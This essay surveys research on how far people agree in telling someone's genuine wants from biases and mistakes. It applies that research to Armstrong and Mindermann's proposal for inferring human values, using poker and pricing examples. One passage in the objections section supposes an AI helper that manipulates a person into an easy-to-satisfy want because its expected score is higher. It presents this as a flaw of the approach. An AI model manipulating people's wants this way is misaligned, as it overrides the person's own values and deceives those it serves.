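These results show that people largely agree about which acts are deliberate. This helps them recognise a slip of the pen, but it doesn't help them much in recognising bias. The student meant to write $50, so her bid was intentional whether or not the digits distorted it.

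### Verdicts on a textbook bias

Researchers have asked people directly about *framing effects*, where people respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. Most decision researchers call this irrational. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who made the effects famous, wrote that people who show them also wish to give consistent answers. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that Kahneman and Tversky supported this claim with anecdotes rather than data.

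People agree much less in experiments. In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Many people choose the certain option when they read that it saves 200, but the gamble when they read that the certain option lets 400 die. McKenzie and colleagues report that Deborah Frisch (1993) asked people who had switched in this way whether the two versions should be treated the same. In one experiment 69 per cent said yes, and in another 47 per cent did.

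McKenzie and colleagues also summarise three of their own experiments, which they had not yet published in full. In one, a doctor can tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80 per cent of people or that 20 per cent remain sick. Participants saw a pie chart showing that both statements describe the same results. Just over half still thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence her.

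In one study, people rated how lean some ground beef was after a friend described it as "85% lean", and again after the friend described it as "15% fat". Their ratings differed 45 per cent of the time. After seeing both descriptions together, participants judged how reasonable it was to rate the beef differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. The average was 4.7, or somewhat unreasonable. Xingyu Shirley Liu, one of the researchers, reports in *Are Framing Effects Reasonable?* that 34 per cent initially called the different ratings reasonable. If we count everyone else as disagreeing, two participants picked at random would give the same verdict 0.34² + 0.66² = 55 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 50 per cent expected if each had tossed a coin.

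Reading an argument on each side barely changed people's minds. The average rose to 5.4, and only 2 per cent changed their ratings of the beef. The arguments also had almost no effect in the third experiment, which used a version of the disease problem. McKenzie and colleagues warn that such results may depend on how the arguments are worded.

Part of the disagreement is about facts. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a speaker's choice of words often carries information. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, and a friend who knows about food may mention the fat in some beef because it has more than most. People who accept this will find it sensible to respond to the wording, while those who think the wording was arbitrary will not. Both may agree that wording should make no difference when it carries no information.

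Anchoring might therefore produce more agreement than framing, because most people know that social security digits contain no information about keyboards. But nobody has tested this, and framing shows that it is risky to assume that ordinary people share specialists' views. Specialists also disagree among themselves about framing.

Even when people all agree on a judgement, they might have judged differently if the same facts had been presented another way. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for jobs at a firm, and it hires 8 men and 2 women, a tenth of each group. A reader who sees only the list of new employees sees mostly men, and may suspect the firm of favouring them. The list of rejected applicants is also mostly men, but these are the people the firm turned down. In ten experiments reported in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, Hsee and Li (2022) found that people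 judge a decision-maker as more discriminatory towards the minority when they see who was accepted than when they see who was rejected, even though either list is enough to work out the other. If a newspaper printed only the list of new employees, its readers might agree with one another partly because of which list they saw.

### Agreement about personality

Psychologists have measured agreement much more thoroughly for personality, by asking several people to rate the same person on traits such as friendliness. In *Interpersonal Perception*, Kenny (2022) reviews this work by dividing the differences between ratings into three parts. The first reflects how observers in general see the person, which he calls consensus. The second reflects the observer's habit of rating everyone high or low. The third, in the last row of the table, is what remains after subtracting the other two. It is mostly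 how a particular observer sees a particular person, along with some random error.

| Source of the differences in ratings | Strangers at first sight | Long acquaintances |
|---|---|---|
| How observers in general see the person | 20% | 39% |
| How the observer sees people in general | 33% | 22% |
| How this observer sees this person, and error | 47% | 39% |

People who know someone well therefore agree about her moderately, but almost as much of what they say is peculiar to each of them. The table's figures are lower than the correlation of 0.64 for intentional acts, partly because a correlation ignores an observer's habit of rating everyone high or low. If we remove that habit from the table too, consensus is 0.20/0.67, or about 0.30, for strangers and 0.39/0.78, or 0.50, for long acquaintances. Agreement about intentional acts still seems higher, perhaps because everyone read the same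 short descriptions, whereas a person's friends have each seen different parts of her life.

Observers agree more about traits they can easily see, such as how outgoing someone is. If the same holds for mistakes, they should agree more about a man who jams a door than about a woman whose bid depends on a number she saw a minute earlier.

Agreement between observers and the person they are judging is lower still. Kenny reports that two acquaintances of a person agree with each other more than either agrees with her. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* compares average ratings across 33,033 people in 152 samples. It finds that people generally rate their own personalities no higher or lower than others rate them, with an average difference of only 0.038 standard deviations. This is consistent with Kenny's finding, because averages can match even if individuals disagree. If Anna rates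 herself 6 and Ben rates himself 4, while their friends rate Anna 4 and Ben 6, both averages are 5.

*Irrational* (2012) argues that people now call any decision they consider foolish "irrational", but that outside gambling they usually don't know what the decision-maker wanted. A man who drives across town to save £2 on petrol looks foolish until we learn that he enjoys the drive. He and his critic may therefore disagree about whether he made a mistake even if they agree on what would count as one.

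Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. Kenny estimates that one person's ratings of others correlate with the truth at about 0.16 for strangers and about 0.32 for people she knows well. If half of all people have a trait, she will be right about whether someone has it roughly 58 per cent of the time for strangers and 66 per cent for people she knows well, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

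Even these modest figures depend on what researchers accept as the truth, which is usually the person's own account, the opinion of people who know her, or a record of her behaviour. Kenny credits the psychologist Arie Kruglanski with observing that such a measure is itself somebody's perception of the person, so every measure of accuracy is a measure of agreement. This seems too strong for talkativeness, because a recorder can count words. The claim is much harder to rebut when the question is whether a student wanted to pay $50, because someone would have to decide how to interpret any instrument's reading.

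### Differences between cultures

Armstrong and Mindermann's main example of disagreement between observers is a study by Joan Miller (1984), who asked people in the United States and India to explain the same kinds of behaviour. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *12.3 Culture*, Americans mostly referred to the person, with remarks like "That's just the type of person she is." Indians more often mentioned circumstances, such as a man being unemployed. Miller concluded that the two groups answered differently because they had different ideas of what a person is, not because of what they knew or how well they could reason.

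Other researchers have found a similar contrast between Americans and East Asians. *Culture and Cause* reports that American and Chinese students saw different causes in social events but not in physical ones. In reports on the same crimes, English-language newspapers gave more weight to the criminal's character, and Chinese-language newspapers gave more to the situation. *Culture and Causal Cognition* relates such findings to a broader difference between a Western "analytic" style of thinking, which focuses on an object and its properties, and an East Asian "holistic" style, which focuses on the object's surroundings. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite Richard Nisbett, Kaiping Peng and colleagues (2001) as evidence that basic intuitions about rationality differ between cultures.

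These differences are evidence that people don't all explain behaviour alike, but they don't show that people disagree about which behaviour reflects what someone wants and which is a mistake. Suppose a man steals a coat. One observer says he is greedy and another says he is out of work. They disagree about why he came to want the coat, and probably about how much to blame him, but they agree that he wanted it and took it on purpose. To test Armstrong's claim across cultures, researchers would have to ask observers whether the man made a mistake by his own standards.

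The opposite claim, that people everywhere sort behaviour into rational and biased in the same way, is also poorly supported. The psychologist Angeline Lillard notes that what we know about folk psychology comes mainly from European-American experience. Agreement among people with similar upbringings can't show whether people raised differently would agree.

The same person may also make different judgements at different times. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig (1983), who studied how the order of survey questions affects the answers. Schuman and Ludwig attributed the effect to a norm of even-handedness, which makes it harder for people who have just claimed a right for their own side to refuse it to others. Such effects make it harder to infer a person's values from a single answer. They weaken claims about agreement less, because people who hear the questions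 in the same order may all change their answers in the same direction.

### The argument for shared assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann end their paper with a short argument about how people can make these judgements, even though the theorem about behaviour applies to human observers too.

1. A person's behaviour does not determine how to divide it into wants and errors, even if we prefer simple explanations.
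2. Different observers nonetheless divide it in similar ways.
3. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they did so without any assumptions in common.
4. Observers therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation.

The argument requires only that people agree more than they would by chance, and the data on intentional acts support that, at least among the people who took part. Armstrong and Mindermann can consistently say that verdicts vary between people and are also correlated, just as Kenny finds both a shared and a personal part in ratings of personality.

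The conclusion is stronger than the premises justify. Observers with different assumptions can still agree on a set of cases because their assumptions have similar effects there. Suppose Anna thinks that people never care about numbers for their own sake, while Ben thinks that people care only about things they would mention if asked. Both will say that the student's digits distorted her bid. But they will disagree about the woman who pays £88 for a vase because her family considers eights lucky. She would readily mention that reason, so only Anna will call its influence a bias. Someone who had asked them only about the keyboard couldn't tell that their assumptions differed.

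We could investigate this the way Malle and Knobe studied the concept of intentional action. They asked 159 students what it means to do something intentionally. Of the 139 who gave more than a synonym, 51 per cent mentioned a decision or intention, 39 per cent a belief about the act or its results, 27 per cent a desire and 23 per cent awareness of what one is doing. Nobody mentioned all four. Judging only by these definitions, we might think people had different concepts that happened to give similar verdicts.

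However, when the researchers changed one detail of a story at a time, people's verdicts changed in the same way. In one story, David wants a coin to land on tails, and it does. When people read that he could almost always make a coin land as he wished, 76 per cent said that he had made it land on tails intentionally. When they read that he had never done better than chance, only 3 per cent did. Most people therefore seem to require skill before they call an action intentional, although hardly any of their definitions of intentional action suggested this. In this case they do seem to share an assumption, and Malle and Nelson conclude that people have a common concept that they can apply but not fully describe.

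Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues found signs of another common assumption in six experiments on how people think others can change their minds. Participants seemed to regard reasoning as a partly independent process, which a person can use to form rational beliefs, desires and intentions but cannot simply override to form irrational ones. People who think this way may doubt that the student could have chosen to want a price near her digits, and so regard her anchored bid as something that happened to her. Nobody has tested whether they do, but such an assumption would incline people to see a bias rather than a strange preference.

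The theorem supports the claim that observers did not learn their assumptions from observation, if the claim means that no set of observations would justify those assumptions to someone who started with none. The theorem does not show that people don't pick up the assumptions through experience. A child who has heard "he didn't mean it" hundreds of times may come to treat bumps and spills as accidents. She would have learned to do so from experience, even though that experience did not prove that they were accidents.

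A child must start with something, or she could not learn from what her parents say. But this could be a general tendency to copy the people around her, and involve no assumptions about wants or errors. Malle and Nelson write that inferring other people's mental states comes as naturally to humans as speaking a language. Children everywhere are ready to learn a language, but which one they speak depends on where they grow up. Agreement within one community is compatible with assumptions that are innate, learned or both.

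### Four ways to explain the agreement

Several explanations of the agreement are plausible, and they predict different patterns of agreement and disagreement.

| Explanation | People should agree most | People should disagree most |
|---|---|---|
| They have similar minds and use them to understand others | When they would react in the same way themselves | When they would react differently, or when the person has an unusual mind |
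| They have similar upbringings and languages | Within a community | Between communities, and more so with age |
| They detect the same real wants and feelings | About people they know well and states that are easy to see | About strangers and hidden states |
| They are mostly asked about easy cases | In examples chosen to illustrate agreement | In cases where the answer is unclear |

**Similar minds.** Armstrong favours this explanation in *Humans interpreting humans*. He lists three statements that he expects most people to accept: someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, someone drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans, and someone close to you who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. He thinks people agree about such things because natural selection gave them the same mental equipment for judging one another, and because they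 tend to judge others with the equipment they use to judge themselves. A person's view of herself will therefore usually resemble other people's views of her.

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman developed a similar idea, the simulation theory, in the 1980s. In their account, an observer predicts what a neighbour will do when she misses a train by imagining himself in her place, with her beliefs and wants, and working out what he would do next. Observers with similar minds will tend to make the same prediction, without needing to know any rules about how people behave.

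Simulation also predicts that observers who fail to allow for differences will overestimate how much others resemble them, an error psychologists call the *false consensus effect*. Kenny finds that people do assume others resemble them, especially members of their own group. But he also finds that a person sees two acquaintances as more like each other than like herself, which is hard to explain if she models everyone on herself. People seem to have a general picture of others as well, and to rely on it most with those they don't know.

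The framing experiments fit simulation better. People whose own ratings of the beef depended on the wording gave an average of 6.4 for how reasonable it was to be influenced in this way, while those whose ratings did not gave 3.3. The disease problem produced a similar difference, 1.3 against 0.1 on a scale from −3 to 3. We would expect this if people judge a reaction by whether they would have it themselves, but also if people who had just reacted to the wording wanted to defend themselves, so the results do not show which explanation is right.

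A further problem is that simulation predicts a reaction without judging whether it is rational. An observer who imagines having the digits 80 might feel drawn towards $50, but he would still have to judge whether that reaction was a mistake. Armstrong's version includes this step, because in it people reuse the way they assess themselves as well as the way they decide. But this makes the bias blind spot hard to explain, since people who assessed themselves and others in the same way should not find so much more bias in others.

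Miller's study gives some evidence that people's judgements agree because they had similar upbringings. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Social Cognitions* reports that, in Miller's study, American and Indian children aged 8 and 11 did not differ in how they explained people's bad behaviour, but 15-year-olds and adults did. We would expect this if people begin with similar ways of explaining behaviour and their cultures then teach them different ones. However, younger children may also give explanations that are too simple to show a difference that already exists.

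*Culture and Cause* also attributes people's explanations to theories they learn from experience and their communities. This fits the finding that cultures differ in how they explain social events but not physical ones, since communities have more to teach about people than about colliding objects. But these results concern whether people explain behaviour by character or by circumstances. A community might teach its members to blame circumstances more without changing what they count as a mistake.

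When two witnesses agree, the simplest explanation is often that they saw the same thing. Similarly, if people have real wants and observers are fairly good at detecting them, the observers' judgements will agree because they are true. In Kenny's model of how people form impressions, agreement depends partly on how much of the same behaviour two judges have seen, and partly on how similarly they interpret it. Judges who see the same act but interpret it differently will still disagree.

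Kenny (2021) suggests that observers agree about a person at first sight because they share stereotypes, for instance about people who dress in a certain way, and later because they have learned what the person is like. This fits the rise in consensus from 20 to 39 per cent and in accuracy from 0.16 to 0.32. But 15 studies that followed the same observers over time found no increase in consensus. Kenny argues that nearly all the increase happens within the first few meetings, before most of these studies took their first measurement.

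People who know someone from different parts of her life form similar impressions of her, which is better evidence that observers detect something real. Kenny cites a review of ratings by friends, roommates, colleagues and relatives, in which the shared impressions of any two of these groups correlated at 0.73 on average. Some of the raters may have talked to one another about the person they rated, but they had mostly seen her in different places.

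David Funder's *realistic accuracy model* describes when this kind of detection should work. The person has to do something relevant to the trait where the observer can see it, and the observer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. *An other perspective on personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) tested predictions from the model using ratings of 44,178 people from 263 samples. Applied to anchoring, the model suggests that an onlooker in the classroom would have little chance of detecting the bias, because he sees only one bid from each student. His confidence that the digits distorted the bids would have to come from being told about the experiment and from what he already thought about numbers and prices.

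The theorem applies to the last step in Funder's model, interpreting what one has seen. Even if a student really does want something, two people who watch her still need an assumption that connects her behaviour to that want. Real wants could therefore explain why observers with suitable assumptions agree, but not why they have those assumptions.

An observer has some evidence besides behaviour, because she can feel her own wants. She may notice that she shouts when she is angry and conclude that others who shout are angry too. This combines the explanation from real wants with the one from similar minds, and is probably closer to what people do than either alone. But it relies on her knowing her own wants and other people resembling her.

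**Easy cases.** Examples of agreement tend to be cases that nobody would dispute, such as the angry man who throws a punch. Suppose that 80 per cent of the acts on a list are clear enough for everyone to give the same verdict, and that people toss a coin to decide the rest. Two observers will agree on all of the clear acts and, on average, half of the others, or 90 per cent of the list, even though their verdicts on the doubtful acts are unrelated.

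Selection can also affect formal models of behaviour. *Humans interpreting humans* points out that researchers often choose scenarios and adjust their models until an agent looks human, for example by assuming that it is nearly rational when it has few possible actions but not when it has many. Armstrong does not object to this as long as researchers admit they are relying on their own judgements of what is rational. If other researchers then find the agent's wants obvious, that is partly because someone designed it that way.

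The evidence on disputed cases fits this explanation. People agree well about whether acts are intentional, but they split almost evenly on whether a patient should let a doctor's wording influence her. The economists who asked people to reconsider choices that broke a rule also disagreed about how many of those choices were mistakes. Selection can't fully explain the agreement, because it doesn't explain why the easy cases are easy. By the theorem, even the man who throws the punch might want peace and be very bad at pursuing it.

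Similar minds and similar upbringings are the most likely explanations for the agreement, but existing studies can't easily separate them because most participants had both in common. To help separate them, researchers could pick ordinary acts at random from people's diaries, describe them to observers in several countries, and ask whether each person got what she wanted or made a mistake. If agreement corrected for chance were nearly as high between countries as within them, upbringing would look less important. Asking the diarists the same question would show how far observers agree with the people they judge.

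### Whether good predictions show that the verdicts are true

People's judgements about one another seem to help them predict behaviour. Someone who decides that her colleague is angry expects a cold reply to her next message, and often gets one. Judgements that were completely wrong about what people want would probably not be so useful.

Successful predictions rule out many accounts of what someone wants. Malle and Knobe described a beginner at darts who hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, and then misses badly on his next attempt. Only 16 per cent of people said that he had hit it intentionally the first time, compared with 55 per cent when the story had him hit it twice in a row. People who called the first hit lucky were in effect predicting that he would miss if he kept throwing, while those who credited him with skill were predicting that he would hit, so enough throws would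 show who was right.

This works for the beginner because the two accounts of him imply different behaviour. Both accounts of the student imply the same bids, so an observer could predict every bid correctly without learning which account is true.

An observer uses one general picture of people, in which they like comfort, dislike pain and lose patience when tired, and it works for thousands of strangers in situations he has never seen before. This is a good reason to think that he has found real patterns in how people behave, and it counts heavily against accounts invented to fit one person. But it doesn't show that his picture is true, because reversing every want and every planner in it would produce another general picture with exactly the same predictions.

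Evolution may also explain why people would predict one another well whether or not they were right about what others want. A reader who commented on *Humans interpreting humans* suggested that people evolved to predict one another, which would make their goals easy for others to reconstruct. But the same reader added that what people call goals might instead be signals that other humans know how to respond to. A friend's anger could be a passing tantrum, a joke or a serious threat, and those who know him can tell which to expect without knowing what, if anything, he ultimately wants. Natural selection would favour correct reactions, and being right about his wants would matter only if it improved those reactions.

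People can also come to fit a verdict because they accept it. Suppose the student hears that everyone regards anchored bids as mistakes. She may start to ignore numbers she has just seen, and apologise when she catches herself using one. Observers who called anchoring a bias will then predict her behaviour better, but her new habits will not show whether her original bid of $50 was a mistake.

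## Whether shared judgements can define what a person wants

Armstrong proposes to build on onlookers' agreement about the student's $50 bid, even though they could all be wrong. If people share assumptions that let them tell wants from errors, a helper could learn those assumptions, apply them to the student and reach the same verdict as most people, without first having to prove the assumptions.

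In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the problem of inferring wants "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" for this reason. A reader asked why it should be easier to learn how people infer one another's wants than to learn the wants themselves. Armstrong answered that the method carries over from one person to the next. A helper who has learned it can infer what both Anna and Ben want, whereas learning only what Anna wants would reveal nothing about Ben.

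### Evidence or definition

This proposal has a modest reading and a bold one. The modest one fits Armstrong's assumption in *Humans interpreting humans* that one human's model of another is informative about what the other wants and how rational she is. On this reading, the student already wants something, and onlookers could all be wrong about what it is. Their judgements are evidence of it, just as several people's guesses are evidence of a parcel's weight.

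He goes further in *Normative assumptions*, where he suggests finding out how people define rationality and using the answer "to define our very values". In the discussion below the Alice post, he also writes that people's assumptions about one another form part of a definition of human values, because values do not exist in the world for anyone to find, whereas people's models of one another's values do. On this reading, onlookers are more like shopkeepers who accept a £10 note. The note is money because people treat it as money, so they could not all turn out to be mistaken about it.

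Suppose that the student and everyone who knows her decide that the keyboard was worth $30 to her. Someone who treats their agreement as evidence can be fairly confident in that figure, but should allow that they may all have made the same mistake. If the keyboard's worth to her is defined as whatever they agree on, they can't be mistaken about it.

If verdicts are evidence, Armstrong has to explain what they are evidence of, since the student's behaviour does not settle it. If they are the definition, he has to decide whose verdicts count and when, because people disagree and change their minds. His phrase "part of" a definition also leaves room for something besides other people's opinions, such as what happens in the student's own mind.

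### A buyer with two parts

Armstrong has tried to make the idea precise using the buyer who offers £2 more for a chocolate bar if a film has just shown either a high number on a wheel or nuts in the bar. Armstrong supposes that this buyer has two inner parts, a *modeller* and an *assessor*.

1. The film and the question "how much would you pay?" reach both parts.
2. The modeller works out what the situation is and sends the assessor the question, along with any details that belong to its picture of the situation.
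3. The assessor sends back a price.
4. The modeller announces that price.

When the film is about nuts, the modeller sends the assessor the question and a note of whether the bar contains them. When the film is about the wheel, the modeller sends only the question, but the assessor has also received the film, so the wheel still changes the price. Armstrong then adds the normative assumption that any detail the modeller does not pass on is irrelevant to what the buyer wants. Under this assumption, the effect of the wheel is a bias and the effect of the nuts is probably a preference.

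He also describes a twin who offers the same prices but whose modeller passes on different details.

| | Film about the wheel | Film about nuts |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer's modeller passes on | The question only | The question and whether there are nuts |
| Verdict on the buyer | Bias | Probably a preference |
| What the twin's modeller passes on | The question and the wheel's number | The question only |
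| Verdict on the twin | Preference | Bias |

Armstrong accepts the verdict that the twin really does like prices near the wheel's number and that nuts sway him against his wishes. But he would not call the twin human. In *Humans interpreting humans*, he explains that his model of what a human would prefer was right about the buyer and wrong about the twin. We can therefore judge both of them by the rule about passing on details, and if we assume that people understand one another, we can expect a real customer to resemble the buyer.

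This approach gives up an idea that many philosophers and computer scientists find attractive, that two systems which respond identically to everything are the same in every way that matters. *Three anchorings* acknowledges this drawback. But the approach lets Armstrong avoid the theorem in its original form, because the theorem concerns a person's policy, and the buyer and his twin share a policy but differ internally.

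The rule can go wrong even for a human-like buyer. A woman may love a café for its quiet without noticing that it is quiet. Her modeller does not pass the quiet on, so the rule counts its effect on her as a bias. If a student takes her digits as a hint about the price, her modeller does pass them on, and the rule would then count a false belief as a want. Armstrong presents the design as a simplified human, and nobody has shown that brains contain two such parts with a clean channel between them.

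The design does show that a normative assumption can be much simpler than the wants it identifies. Armstrong gives another example, a rule for reading computer programs. If a program has one component that scores histories and another that uses those scores to pick actions, the rule counts the first component as the program's wants. The rule takes a few lines to state, even if a full list of the scores would be enormous. It would identify nothing in a human brain, so Armstrong hopes for a longer rule that relies on facts about how people work.

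### Money or love

Armstrong's other example is a poker hand, which he first described in *Poker example*. Alice has two kings, and the five shared cards include another king and two tens, so she has a full house. Only four tens can beat it. Bob could hold any of 990 pairs of cards, and only one, the other two tens, would give him that hand. But he has been playing very confidently. Alice decides to call, which means matching his bet so that they compare cards.

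She may want money and be judging by the cards, in which case she expects to win. Or she may want Bob, hope that a big win will put him in a good mood, and be judging by his confidence, in which case she expects to lose. The two wants are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

Armstrong and Mindermann write out a short program for each version of Alice. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Someone who could read the program would know which Alice was playing, though her action does not reveal it. The table gives all four combinations.

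| How Alice estimates her chances | She wants to win | She wants to lose |
|---|---|---|
| From the cards, so she expects to win | Calls | Folds |
| From Bob's confidence, so she expects to lose | Folds | Calls |

Armstrong accepts that watching Alice for longer would distinguish an ordinary woman who wants money from an ordinary woman who wants Bob. We could see how she responds when Bob flirts with her, what she confesses to her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. But these observations couldn't rule out an Alice who wants Bob and still behaves in every situation like someone who wants money. We never consider this Alice because she doesn't fit our model of a human being.

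### What the inner states mean

The programs seem to reveal what Alice wants because they contain phrases like "chance of winning". But the programmer chose those labels, and a brain doesn't come with any. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong asks what would justify them. He considers a program that combines two estimates, one based on the cards and one on Bob's behaviour. The first is hard to misread because it rises as Alice's cards improve. The second is just a number that falls as Bob looks more confident. If Alice thinks Bob is bluffing when he looks confident, the number labelled "chance of winning" is really her chance of losing. If she folds when it is low, she is folding a hand she expects to win.

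If the number for Bob's behaviour shifted in the right direction whenever he revealed his cards, or if it also rose when Alice's own hand was strong, it would be reasonable to read it as an estimate of her chances. Armstrong thinks that if an agent's inner workings are rich enough and connect well enough to the world, only a few interpretations of them will make sense.

His example of a mistake comes from the word game Codenames. Bob says "aquatic", hoping that Alice will pick "dolphin", but she picks "New York", which is on the coast. Her model of how Bob connects words is bad, and it gets worse every round. If that model were all we knew about, we might suspect her of trying to lose. But if it is part of a larger model of Bob, which she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, the better explanation is that she is trying to understand him and failing.

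When a person imagines a situation and labels some of the possible outcomes as better or worse, Armstrong calls the imagined situation and its labels a *proto-preference*. He proposes to collect proto-preferences from a person's brain and combine them into a reward function.

A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that the collector would need to know which labels are the person's own. If Anna is thinking about Ben, her brain contains a small model of him, with labels for what is good and bad for him. These labels describe what she imagines Ben wants, so a helper who counted them as Anna's would be mistaken about what she wants. The commenter also asked whether reflexes express values. Armstrong sensibly replied that they don't, but that a person's attitude to her own reflexes does, which is another normative assumption.

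It is unclear how much brain research could help. Armstrong is confident that it could establish whether people are truthful when they call anchoring a bias, but he admits that this is closer to science fiction than to current methods. The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would doubt that anyone could extract such models within ten years. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong called the programme very preliminary.

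### Objections to relying on shared judgement

If people agree because they share the same mental equipment, as Armstrong thinks, they may all be making the same error, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests. Suppose that five friends of the student are each right 70 per cent of the time about whether a bid was a mistake, and that an observer starts from even odds. If the friends err independently and all call the bid a mistake, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If they all rely on the same assumptions about people, and so are always right or wrong together, their five verdicts are no stronger evidence than one, and the odds are only 7 to 3.

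He could reply that the student's mind works the same way as her friends' minds. If they understand her by consulting their own reactions, a quirk that they all share is probably a quirk of hers too, and makes their verdict more accurate. This reply works best for ordinary people with ordinary wants. It helps less if the student is unusual, or if her friends share a fault that affects how they judge others but not how they choose.

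If shared judgements define what a person wants, her friends' shared judgement cannot be wrong, so the objection disappears. Many people would count this against the definition, because it seems possible for a whole family to misunderstand a daughter, and even to persuade her that they are right.

*People judge by standards they would revise.* A critic in the same discussion imagined a case in which people judge that someone wants X but would conclude, after longer reflection, that she wants Y. A machine that copied their present judgement would give her X. Armstrong asked what it means to say that she "actually" wants Y. The critic suggested that it means, roughly, that people would conclude this if they had plenty of time and information. The critic would not accept a machine that acted on judgements based on bad information or confused philosophy.

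Armstrong also fears that relying on today's judgements would prevent moral improvement. He would therefore include people's wants about their own wants, and broad ideals such as everyone living a happy and worthwhile life. He would keep even a want that the person disowns, but give it very little weight. If an interviewer dislikes an applicant's accent and wishes he did not, his reward function would still include some of that dislike. Another commenter suggested extracting the method by which a brain infers other people's wants and running it for much longer than any person could. Armstrong's approach still requires someone to decide how much weight to give each want, and the commenter's requires someone to decide how long the reflection should last and what information it should start from.

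Another difficulty is that a helper can influence what people come to want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a helper who can either leave a person alone or manipulate her into pursuing a want that is easy to satisfy. He is 99 per cent sure that the new want would not really be hers. Suppose she scores 10 if he leaves her alone. If he manipulates her, she scores 600 by the new want but only 5 by the old one. His expected score for manipulating her is 0.01 × 600 + 0.99 × 5 = 10.95, which is more than 10, so he manipulates her. He would have even more reason to do so if people's later judgements helped to define what she wants, because she and the friends who see her happily pursuing the new want may well call it hers.

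*Verdicts shift with culture and wording.* Armstrong and Mindermann note that any way of dividing a person's behaviour into wants and errors carries information about whoever made the division, including his culture, his personality and how someone put the question to him. We can allow for these influences if we treat verdicts only as evidence, as we do with a witness's testimony. The problem is more serious if verdicts define what the student wants, because her wants would then change when a stranger from another country judged her or someone reworded the question.

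One reply is to consult only judges from the person's own community. Stephen Stich challenges similar proposals about good reasoning by asking whether the relevant "folk" are analytic philosophers, Westerners in general, East Asians or the Yanomami, according to a review of his *Collected Papers, Volume 2* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Most people belong to several communities, and a dissenter may reject the standards of all of them.

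A better reply is to rely on people's judgements only where they are stable. Armstrong says something similar about the rule that one should help a drowning person. The words in such a rule apply clearly to some cases and less clearly to others, so he would ascribe a strong preference in the clear cases and a weaker one as the cases become less clear. Onlookers could then settle that a man with a jammed door wanted to get into his office, but leave open whether a patient was wrong to let a doctor's wording influence her. A helper would get fewer answers this way, but they would depend less on whom he asked.

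*Correcting people's verdicts is circular.* People find more bias in others than in themselves, so a careful helper would want to correct their verdicts, and would first have to decide which ones are errors. But giving a verdict is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. An onlooker who calls the bid a mistake might believe it was sensible and always say the opposite of what he believes. The critic concluded that people's methods of inferring wants are just as hard to identify as the wants. Armstrong conceded that extracting the methods is no easier, but he does not consider either task insoluble.

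This circularity does not necessarily defeat the approach. People with several imperfect thermometers can compare them and stop using one that disagrees with the rest. Similarly, a helper could start by assuming that onlookers with nothing at stake mostly mean what they say, and use their verdicts to identify unreliable judges. This answers the charge of circularity only by accepting a starting assumption, which the theorem had already shown to be necessary. A different assumption might have led the helper to different conclusions. After listing many difficulties with the approach, one critic still called it the most promising way to learn human values.

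### Whether ordinary intuition can set the standard of rationality

Philosophers had already argued about a similar proposal for good reasoning. Nelson Goodman held that a rule of inference is justified if it fits the inferences people accept, and that an inference is justified if it fits the rules they accept. When the two conflict, people adjust one or the other until they match. Stich and Nisbett, in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980), call this match between rules and practice *reflective equilibrium*, a term they borrowed from John Rawls, who credited Goodman with the idea.

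Stich and Nisbett conclude that something is seriously wrong with Goodman's account because it counts plainly invalid rules as justified. In the gambler's fallacy, for example, someone who bets on tails after six heads may, if asked, state the rule that a run of one result makes the other more likely, and accept it on reflection. Her rule matches her practice, so the account counts it as justified, even though she is wrong about the coin.

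The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended ordinary intuition in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). He compared reasoning to grammar. Linguists work out the rules of English from speakers' intuitions about which sentences sound right. A tired speaker may produce a muddled sentence, but it makes little sense to say that English speakers in general are wrong about English grammar. Cohen thought that the standards of good reasoning come from people's intuitions in the same way. He concluded that psychologists can show that people slip, fall for illusions or lack education, but not that their underlying ability to reason is faulty. His reason was that we work out both the ability and the standard for judging it from the same intuitions.

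The disagreement depends on whether anything besides intuition can show that people are wrong. Nothing else can in grammar, but the results of many tosses can show that people are wrong about coins. Someone who keeps paying extra to bet on tails will lose money, however settled her rule is, so Stich and Nisbett have the better argument about coins. Cohen could reply that the gambler misapplied a deeper principle that she would accept. But if any error counts as a slip whenever some deeper principle would correct it, no experiment could count against him.

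Wants resemble grammar in some ways and coins in others. No test comparable to tossing a coin repeatedly can show what a keyboard is worth to the student, so the objection is weaker against Armstrong's proposal than against Goodman's. But a want is not simply a convention, as grammar is. The student may feel pleased or disappointed when the keyboard arrives, whatever her friends decided, and most people would treat her feelings as a check on that decision.

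Stich himself later rejected this whole way of setting standards. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* (1988), he argues that if people think in different ways, we cannot use reflective equilibrium to choose between them. Two communities could each make their rules and practice consistent and still disagree with each other. Armstrong's definition has the same problem, unless he accepts that the two communities would be right about different things.

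### Whether there is a rational self beneath the errors

Even if everyone agrees that the digits distorted the student's bid, it doesn't follow that she had a true price for the keyboard, according to Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016). In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they say that many behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that causes errors. On this view, the economist's job is to remove the errors and recover the inner agent's preferences. Infante and colleagues object that psychology gives us no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

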